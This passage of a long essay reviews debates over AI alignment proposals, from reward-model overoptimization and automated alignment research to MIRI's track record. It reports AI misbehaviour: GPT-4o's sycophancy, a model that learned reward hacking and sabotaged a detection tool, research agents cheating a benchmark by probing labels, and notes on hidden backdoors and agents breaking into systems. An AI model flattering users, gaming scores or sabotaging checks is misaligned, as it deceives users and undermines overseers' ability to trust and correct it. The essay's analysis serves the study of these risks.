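The simplest method they tested is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. They measured how far selection had moved the answers from those of the starting model using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For best-of-n, it comes to roughly log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

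R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The true reward is zero at the start, rises, and peaks at d = a/2b with a value of a²/4b. After that, more optimization makes the answers worse, even while their scores continue to improve.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
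| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer gets the best result by stopping at 148 answers. Going on to 24 million takes enormous extra work and gives a result no better than a single answer. If a better reward model halved b, the peak would move out to d = 4 and be twice as high, but the reward would still fall beyond it.

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve, d(a − b log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more data generally gave better results. In their experiments, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point acted much like stopping training early, and did not yield more true reward for the same divergence.

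Their judge was a model, so the fitted numbers may not carry over to people. Some human evidence does support the basic pattern. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) optimised summaries against a reward model and had people rate them. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation people liked them less while the predicted ratings kept rising.

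Quintin Pope had complained in a comment on Wentworth's post that nobody had given a clear mechanism by which rewarding an AI for smiles must fail. These experiments supply a mechanism by showing that optimizing against a fixed, imperfect score can backfire. They don't show that failure is inevitable, or how long a developer can postpone it with better reward models and new comparisons.

### When the raters are part of the problem

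Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its judge. A different problem arises if the judge is wrong, because a perfect reward model will copy the error.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-known case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on such preferences rewards flattery even if everyone involved would say they want the truth.

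OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and endorsed bad decisions. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

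GPT-4o's flattery is a mild version of what Yudkowsky expected from Hibbard's 2004 amendment, except that the approval came from thumbs-up ratings instead of programmers saying yes. Training strengthened the answers that people rewarded, and some of those answers were flattery. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned to win approval.

A more capable system could manipulate its raters on purpose. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) lists some ways an agent that learns its values from questions and answers could steer the replies. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words, or ask leading questions. His most interesting example is the trolley problem. Most people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, but far fewer would push someone in front of the train to stop it. An agent could therefore get the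 answer it preferred by choosing which case to describe. All of these methods would work even if the agent recorded the answers correctly.

### When cheating spreads

Rewarding outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, avoids flattery but gives the model something else to exploit. Instead of fixing a program, the model can make it exit early with a signal that every test has passed.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model documents describing some cheats, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways they had not trained, such as reasoning about harmful goals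 and cooperating with imaginary attackers. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage it 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF then made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still often misbehaved when it acted as an agent. The tank story fits this result better than the smiley faces do, because the good behaviour did not carry over from the kind of situation covered in training to another kind.

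Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting mostly prevented it from becoming misaligned elsewhere, though it still cheated. Betley similarly found that giving a harmless reason for requesting insecure code prevented wider misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues had deliberately taught the model about cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the 12% is weak evidence of how often models in public use do such things. The study does show that a reward error in one narrow task can affect a model's behaviour well outside it.

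### Was anyone vindicated?

Hibbard was right that machines could learn to recognise what people like and that developers could use the result to train more capable machines. His argument about the recogniser also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Counting all possible concepts proved a poor guide to which ones a neural network will learn, and a current chatbot can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. Gao's finding that larger reward models do better fits Hibbard's claim that a better machine would draw better distinctions.

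Yudkowsky had also ridiculed the idea of training a network on won and lost chess games and expecting it to produce winning moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now evaluates positions with a neural network, although it still searches through possible moves.

Neural networks still make mistakes that no person would make. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that changes too small to see can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Such images very rarely occur by chance, but a search for high scores can find them. A network that recognises ordinary faces very well can therefore still be unsafe as a target for a powerful optimiser.

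Yudkowsky's argument about the goal has held up better. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he restated it as a warning that early success can mislead. At first the AI makes real people smile and the method seems to work, and the disaster comes only when the AI is more capable. Overoptimization follows the same pattern on a small scale, and the GPT-4o update did well in its tests before it failed in use. But nobody has tested the catastrophic version. Whether a system that understands what people value would also pursue it is a separate dispute.

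Yudkowsky and the developers of RLHF were talking about different levels of optimization. He described a machine that could rebuild the world to raise its score, while they trained models a limited distance from human text and then stopped. This difference does not explain Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hibbard, who proposed his recogniser as the permanent basis of a superintelligence's values. The success of InstructGPT cannot vindicate that proposal, which Hibbard himself had withdrawn ten years earlier.

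The trouble also arises without superintelligence. Flattery and faked test results appeared in systems that people could still inspect and correct, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right about the mechanism but too pessimistic about what could be done in the meantime. Fresh comparisons, penalties and early stopping have for years been good enough to make models useful, even though he wrote that there are no "bandaids" for problems of this kind.

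It was right to reject a learned measure of happiness as the final goal of a machine far more capable than people. But that was not a reason to give up on learning rewards from people, and the 2008 essay came close to saying so. The remaining objection is that developers find the peak in Gao's curve by asking people whether the answers are still getting better, and they lose that check when a system's work becomes too hard for people to judge.

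## What became of the idea of using AI to align AI?

When a system's work becomes too hard for people to judge, one remedy is to have another AI help, either by pointing out flaws in the work or by taking over the research on how to align its successors. In 2022 Wentworth called this the most common bad idea among newcomers. Within a year, OpenAI had made a version of it official policy.

In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) that he had stopped looking for a once-and-for-all solution. He argued that people only had to build an automated researcher that could make more progress on alignment than they could, and then check its work. He expected such a researcher to be easier to align than a general-purpose agent, because it could do without long-term goals, a lasting memory or an internet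 connection. It would not compete in a market either, so its makers could accept a fairly high safety tax.

In July 2023 OpenAI assigned this work to a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) describes their plan, which was to build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI researcher and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. Leike and others have since continued this line of research at Anthropic.

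### The ignorant client

Wentworth explained his objection in March 2023 in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023), which begins with a comic video. In the video, a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who delegate alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position.

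In Wentworth's main example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model answers by predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer, even though it is worthless. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

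He also doubted that such a client could find a good expert. People who know little about a subject cannot reliably tell an expert from a confident fool, so if they train an AI on their own ratings, they may reward answers that are confident but wrong. Worse, they may not notice the mistake, and then they cannot fix it by trial and error.

Yudkowsky made the same point more starkly in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, arguing that people cannot inspect the output of a far more capable system and work out whether its consequences will be good. MIRI's online answers to accompany its 2025 book address a related argument, that developers must race ahead so that researchers have advanced AI to study. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?* replies that existing models already offer enough to study for decades, since nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Sydney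 chatbot threatened its users. This reply counts against waiting for a human-level AI researcher, because somebody would have to build one first, but it counts less strongly against using the models that companies already sell.

Wentworth's advice was milder than the phrase "bad idea" suggests. He thought a client with some understanding would do better than one with none. He told people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about aligning systems much smarter than themselves, which they can do without giving up on delegating.

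### Is checking easier than producing?

Evan Hubinger replied to Wentworth's 2022 post that these ideas are whole research topics and reasonable ones to work on, but his reply left open whether the research would succeed. Leike was optimistic because he thought evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, football fans can follow a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare phones they could never build. Mathematicians know many problems where finding a solution seems to take enormous effort but checking one is quick. Leike also gave counterexamples. Buyers cannot tell whether a food supplement works, and nobody can look at encrypted data and see whether it contains a picture of a dog.

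His evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large AI conference that sent the same papers to two committees. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed on 77% of their decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable, because about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

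These figures are compatible. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree about a quarter of the time. Then the papers that a committee accepts and the other rejects make up an eighth of all submissions, which is half of what that committee accepts. Two committees that picked a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% is better than chance, but not by much. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since reviewers can share a mistake.

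Leike also argued that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers face the same problem, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. A reviewer of Wentworth's 2023 post replied with much the same argument. It is a good answer to the claim that outsiders can never recognise sound work, but people and AI systems may make different kinds of errors. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, pointed out that selecting an AI for proposals that look promising also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. Leike acknowledged that deliberately deceptive work might be much harder to check. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

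The time saved by checking therefore matters less than how often reviewers accept bad work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one proposal in 100 is sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsound ones. Only about 15% of the proposals they accept are then sound. If training an AI to win approval raises the 5% to 20%, that share drops to about 4%. Having the AI produce more proposals of the same quality does not increase the share in either case.

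In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop this worry without assuming that the AI wants to deceive anyone. They are most concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how far experimental results from today's models apply to future ones, and combining many studies into a single estimate of whether the next system is safe. Ten studies that share one mistaken theory of how models behave may provide little more evidence than one.

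They expect such errors to be harder to find when AIs do the research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. An AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

### When there is a score to raise

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise systems far more capable than themselves, so researchers began with a substitute. In 2023 Collin Burns, Leike and others at OpenAI studied what they called weak-to-strong generalization. A small model labels some data, making mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. If the larger model merely copies its teacher, it will repeat the mistakes, but if the training brings out what it already knows, it may do better. They measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

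PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine Claude agents working in parallel. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. On a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, two of the human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

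Some of this success was specific to the test. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test data. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another strong one failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a commercial-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

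The agents also cheated. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues admit that they had predicted none of the cheats they found. To that extent they were ignorant clients, even though they had chosen the problem because it was easy to score. But they caught the cheating, and they report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. This supports Leike's claim, at least for work of this kind.

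Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved from this substitute problem to faults that people find in real assistants. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor.

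For each fault, the score combined results from three to five public tests. Chen and colleagues measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one on each test, then took the geometric mean. A method therefore scored zero if it brought no improvement on just one of the tests. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, copied a stronger model's answers or used the test data.

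The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their top-scoring methods also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues checked for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance.

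For comparison, they paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods of their own. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the faults and had up to eight hours to work. The researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw their results and could not revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. The scoring rule probably also widened the gap. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact, and a researcher who had seen one result might have fixed the problem. The study is good evidence that agents can search quickly for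 a method that works, but it provides little evidence about whether they have better ideas than people.

Another result bears more directly on Wentworth's objection. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs with a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Expert advice on methods apparently added nothing. But people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, and a client's expertise would count most in those decisions.

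In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It raised the model's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

These results are hard to reconcile with the advice that most people should ignore the idea. A newcomer who took that advice in 2022 would have left a line of research that now produces usable methods for reducing known faults. Wentworth could fairly reply that these are not the faults he was worried about. In 2023 he had already distinguished the expertise needed to align systems much smarter than people from "hacky tricks" that most researchers expect to fail on such systems. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that people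 can already measure, and did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When there is no score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions with no agreed measure of success. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results.

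The agents handled the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they stopped with more than half their model budget unspent.

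Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. But repeating one experiment with an OpenAI model led to similar failures. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, so a weaker model cannot explain the difference in results. The two systems were organised differently, but the most obvious contrast is that Chen's agents received a score after every attempt and could keep whatever raised it. An agent cannot learn from a score alone that it has chosen the wrong question or that a negative result proves nothing.

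Kirgis's result does not prove Wentworth right either. He feared work that looks good but is wrong, whereas these papers looked bad to their readers. Those readers had also spent months on the same questions, so they were about as expert as a client can be. The experiment shows that agents could not yet do this research well, but it didn't test whether less expert readers would catch the errors in better work.

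For the same reason, a long run of successes like Chen's could not refute the objection. A test score stands in for the client's judgement, and Wentworth's argument concerns clients who do not know what to test. People had already noticed the faults on Chen's list and learned to measure them. A new kind of fault in a more capable system would have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

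*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* expects people to automate experimental research first, because they can check it against results, and then use it to help automate more conceptual research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* was less hopeful, because developers who automate capabilities research can judge it by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment researchers have to rely on fallible human judgement. If so, automation may speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind capabilities research.

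### A test that could settle it

A better test would use research whose quality the experimenters know but the reviewers do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using problems that specialists can judge easily but outsiders cannot, and finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. They also suggest telling one team's agents to hide errors in a collection of papers and having another team try to find them with AI help.

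The most informative figure would be how much flawed work the reviewers accept. Experimenters could track it as the agents become more capable and are trained harder to win approval. If the figure stayed low even when reviewers knew much less than the agents, Leike's argument would hold over that range and Wentworth's main objection would be much weaker. If it rose while the reviewers remained just as confident, the objection would hold for the work that people most want to delegate. Even a good result would come from problems that some human expert can judge, so relying on it for systems beyond every expert would require a further argument.

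## How good is the early critics' record, and how much deference does it earn?

A newcomer who cannot check every old refutation may rely on the critics' reputation instead. The early critics' record on the main proposals is mixed. They underestimated how much imitation, AI that only advises, and automated research would deliver, but they were right that it is dangerous to make a learned score an AI's final goal. The rest of their record is harder to judge because they and their readers disagree about what their best-known argument claimed.

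### The wish and the broom

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagines that your mother is trapped in a burning building and you own a machine that grants wishes exactly as specified. You wish for her to get further from the centre of the building, and an explosion throws her out. If you add that she must survive, she may survive with terrible burns. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to contain every judgement you would make about the outcome, and that no short list covers them all.

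Nate Soares, who later co-wrote MIRI's 2025 book with Yudkowsky, told a similar story in a 2017 talk. In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for fictional AI. The broom's goal leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. It also gives the broom no reason to stop, because another bucket might raise its confidence that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

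GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, behaved differently from the machine and the broom. If you asked it how to get somebody out of a fire, it explained how to get them out unharmed, even if you hadn't specified that.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore think alignment easier than they had thought before. He distinguished three things:

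- **Understanding.** A machine understands human values if it can predict, for example, which rescue people would prefer. This may not help anyone, because the machine could lie about what it knows or say nothing.
- **An explicit function.** Value specification is the problem of producing a function that ranks outcomes as people would, so that anyone can describe an outcome and read off a verdict.
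- **Caring.** A machine cares about human values if it tries to bring about the outcomes that people rank highly.

Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to supplying the function, because it could judge whether an outcome was good about as sensibly as an average person. He complained that MIRI had said it would be hard both to supply the function and to make an AI care about good outcomes, but that its researchers now talked as if only the caring had ever mattered. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

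### MIRI's replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because nobody knows a reliable way to put a chosen goal into a machine, and a complicated goal makes this harder and more dangerous than a simple one. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but do not solve the main difficulty.

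Rob Bensinger, a long-standing colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, conceded that neither of them had predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general, and that this had changed some of their views about AI. But he saw no reason for much optimism about alignment unless someone could say how to use this ability. He argued that a short program can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that this solves the problem. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas developers could build a language model's judgement into the system itself.

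Bensinger also explained why he expected caring to lag behind understanding. False beliefs about chemistry lead a machine to make mistakes in other areas, so training for almost any useful skill tends to correct those beliefs. But a machine that cares about the wrong thing can be just as good at chemistry. Suppose its makers want it to produce diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that producing diamonds will help. It will do everything its makers reward, so it will get the same reward in training as a machine that wants diamonds.

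A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers choose what training rewards. If half the examples concern good conduct, training penalizes the machine for bad conduct as surely as for bad chemistry, and the feedback gets finer as the machine's mistakes get subtler. This is a good answer for conduct that the examples cover, but it does not help with Bensinger's diamond-maker, which behaves perfectly throughout training.

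Soares said that he could barely half see Barnett's point, and that nobody could connect GPT-4's verdicts, in the form they took, to a superintelligent optimiser. He predicted that if developers trained one of the next models only on text from before 1990 and asked it what superintelligent machines should do, it would not invent the indirect schemes that alignment researchers had devised. One such scheme is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares admitted that this experiment would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

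### Which reading do the old texts support?

Several passages favour Barnett. In the cauldron talk, Soares said that most of the critical work was in designing a good process for learning values and connecting the machine's search for actions to the result. In a 2016 paper, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk that year, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who write the wrong utility function.

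MIRI's defenders can point to the same paper by Soares, who warns in the abstract that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. MIRI's technical agenda compares this to people using contraception even though they have worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Bensinger added that MIRI had explicitly said in its first agenda, in 2014, that poor language ability was not the problem.

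One passage supports both sides. A page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas, describes a function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return our true values, which "probably solves the whole problem". It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal for finding such a function. Barnett read the passage as proof that MIRI considered value specification central. But the function would have to capture what people truly value "in all its glory", which is far more than an average person's verdict.

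One commenter thought the two sides were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they want and what they would do. MIRI often meant what people would conclude after long and careful reflection, including about situations nobody has yet imagined. GPT-4 can report the first, but working out the second might take as much originality as new science. On this reading, Yudkowsky's 2008 advice to go beyond human-labelled data was about borderline cases that no labeller has seen.

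Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with a more limited machine that carries out a single task, such as curing cancer, without harmful side effects. Such a machine needs only a rough idea of what people find acceptable, yet Yudkowsky had still called building it "insanely difficult". He also wrote in 2022 that he was not demanding perfect values, only a machine that would not kill everybody. An ordinary person's judgement seems good enough for that.

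Barnett is right that MIRI's public examples were mostly about badly written goals, and that readers who took them as forecasts expected machines far more literal-minded than GPT-4. MIRI had, however, distinguished understanding from caring all along. Barnett also overstates his claim about the function, which by his own definition must be safe for a machine to optimise. A language model's verdict on ordinary outcomes is much like the score of a good reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that heavy optimisation against such scores makes results worse. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary questions therefore do not show that its verdicts would stay reliable if a machine searched for outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highly, whether or not they were good.

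### "AGI Ruin" after four years

The argument with Barnett was about texts from before 2018. Yudkowsky's fullest later statement is "AGI Ruin", his June 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. Christiano replied about two weeks later, agreeing with roughly half of it. In spring 2026, a LessWrong writer who is not an alignment researcher reviewed how each item looked after four years of progress.

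He still agreed with most of it, but now thought less of Yudkowsky's judgement and more of Christiano's. He complained that much of the argument depends on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", with no indication of how powerful or how far. Christiano had correctly predicted that developers would train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and that such systems would speed up software engineering well before anyone built a machine that could take over.

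Yudkowsky often says that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The reviewer replied that some people who disagree with him about the landing had predicted the path quite well.

His more specific criticisms drew good objections from commenters:

- Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can build a system that drives only red cars, because the same skill drives blue ones. The reviewer thought this had turned out wrong, since developers spend billions on training for particular skills and those skills improve fastest. Commenters replied that each new generation of models improves at nearly everything, and that the skill developers have trained hardest, software engineering, is one that safety researchers would rather AI did not have. One of them remarked that the question was hard to settle without figures from the laboratories.
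- The reviewer argued that safety methods need only carry over from each model to the next, slightly better one. A commenter answered that danger may not grow in step with capability. It could stay near zero for many small improvements and then climb steeply, so a long run of uneventful releases would say little about the next.
- Yudkowsky doubted that people could check a powerful system's plans. The reviewer had seen AI do security research better than he could, and thought he could have followed all of it if it had explained itself. A commenter pointed out that understanding a complicated design might take months or years, which people may not have.
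- The reviewer noted that current models accept new instructions halfway through a task, although the old theory says that an agent should resist changes to its goal. One commenter thought today's models too incoherent to test the theory.

The last of these criticisms looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems a few months after he wrote it. The break-in shows that agents can go far beyond what anyone asked of them, although it was not resistance to new instructions.

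One commenter doubted that Christiano was so far ahead. Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about how soon AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He reportedly now gives only a 40% chance to the slow transition he used to expect, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Yudkowsky has also made at least one testable prediction, so the complaint that he avoids them is not quite fair. In 2022 he opened a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find a useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been new to scientists in 2006. He bet the price down to 25%.

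Much of the list cannot be scored yet because it concerns machines that nobody has built. Those items don't count for or against Yudkowsky's record, so readers have to judge them by their arguments.

### Did MIRI's case change?

In the 2007 story, the machine does exactly what you said. MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a different failure. As *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* summarises it, machine learning gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training, and those drives lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. That essay takes the worry seriously but presents it as less troubling than Yudkowsky does.

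The emphasis has moved from goals that people state badly to goals that machines never acquire. Some of MIRI's critics think a new argument has replaced one that failed. The contraception analogy counts against that view, because it already described a creature that knows what its maker "wanted" and wants something else. But Bensinger has said that, in retrospect, MIRI should have been more explicit about this part of the problem. Soares has also accepted that one possible reason for the old worry, that an AI would develop with very little exposure to people, does not apply to language models, though he did not remember anyone relying on it.

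The practical advice seems to have changed as well. "AGI Ruin" says that the world cannot just decide not to build AGI, whereas the book calls for an international agreement to stop. The reviewer cited the book as evidence against the list. A commenter replied that the original item made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. That is a fair reading, but few people in 2022 would have guessed from the text that such a halt would become MIRI's main proposal.

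### A scorecard

The table lists eight old claims, some from MIRI's critics of particular proposals and some about AI in general. In one, from Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower programs, and contrasted this with what people would build if they thought about safety from the start. Another, which Yudkowsky applauded in a 2010 comment, is that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence.

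| Old claim | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be | How it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can write down human values as a short list of rules | Rules that keep missing cases | A short list that works in new situations | Held up; developers have machines learn from examples |
| A machine can know what people want and not do it | Models that can explain the right action but take another | Understanding that reliably brings good behaviour | Held up in today's systems; untested in much more capable ones |
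| Pushing hard on a learned measure of approval makes things worse | Scores that rise while quality falls | Scores and quality that rise together without limit | Held up in experiments |
| The fastest route to AGI is a pile of machine learning, not a design built for safety | Leading systems that even their makers find hard to understand | Leading systems built from a theory of safe AI | Held up so far |
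| AI will understand language only shortly before it can control the world | Fluent AI and overwhelming AI arriving close together | A long gap between the two | Fluency came earlier than MIRI expected; the length of the gap is still open |
| A small team with little computing power could suddenly build a world-changing AI | A leap by an obscure group | Steady progress that needs huge amounts of computing | Looks wrong so far |
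| Useful skills bring dangerous skills with them | Broad gains from narrow training | Models that excel only where people want them to | Disputed |
| People cannot check a powerful AI's plans | Reviewers who approve harmful plans | Reviewers who keep catching them as AI improves | Undecided |

Adding up the rows would be misleading, because a different choice of eight would give a different total and some rows matter more than others. The claim about the small team, for example, once supported much of MIRI's strategy, since a sudden leap would leave no time to learn from mistakes. Some of its defenders now say MIRI only wanted people to be ready for that possibility, and a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky does leave the speed open.

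### Why famous reversals mislead

People who think the early critics were usually wrong tend to cite imitation, reward models and AI that advises. These examples are famous because developers turned them into products.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critics dismissed 100 proposals and were right about 90. Those 90 failed, and hardly anyone remembers them. The other ten became well-known systems. A historian who collects only famous cases will find that the critics were wrong every time, even though their error rate was 10%.

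The record is also biased in the critics' favour. If five of the 90 forgotten ideas would have worked, but everybody gave up on them after reading the refutation, their dismissals look correct. Radford Neal worries about these cases, in which newcomers accept a mistaken objection and move on, and they can't be found by looking at a list of successful products.

A fairer count would start from a dated document and check what became of everything it rejects. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky, for instance, mentions Kurzweil's and Schmidhuber's proposals as well as tool AI. Only tool AI became a widely used kind of system. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the critics do better on this list than on a list of famous reversals. Even a complete count wouldn't show whether each dismissal was reasonable when the critics made it.

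### Garfinkel's case against deference

The same problem affects the best-known attempt to judge Yudkowsky's record. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) responded to an essay in which Yudkowsky treated extinction as practically certain and said that humanity could at best hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, put the risk from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent. He accepted that newcomers have to defer to somebody, but thought they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject.

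He gave six examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he apparently thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario in which a few programmers in a basement build an AI that rewrites itself and soon transforms the world.

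The remaining examples depend more on Garfinkel's own views. He thought that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had important gaps, although Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% at the time. He also criticised a 2016 argument about advanced AI that was based on theorems about consistent choice. He had never seen Yudkowsky publicly acknowledge these misses.

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He gave himself about a 50% chance of having to correct something. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him and has often warned against it.

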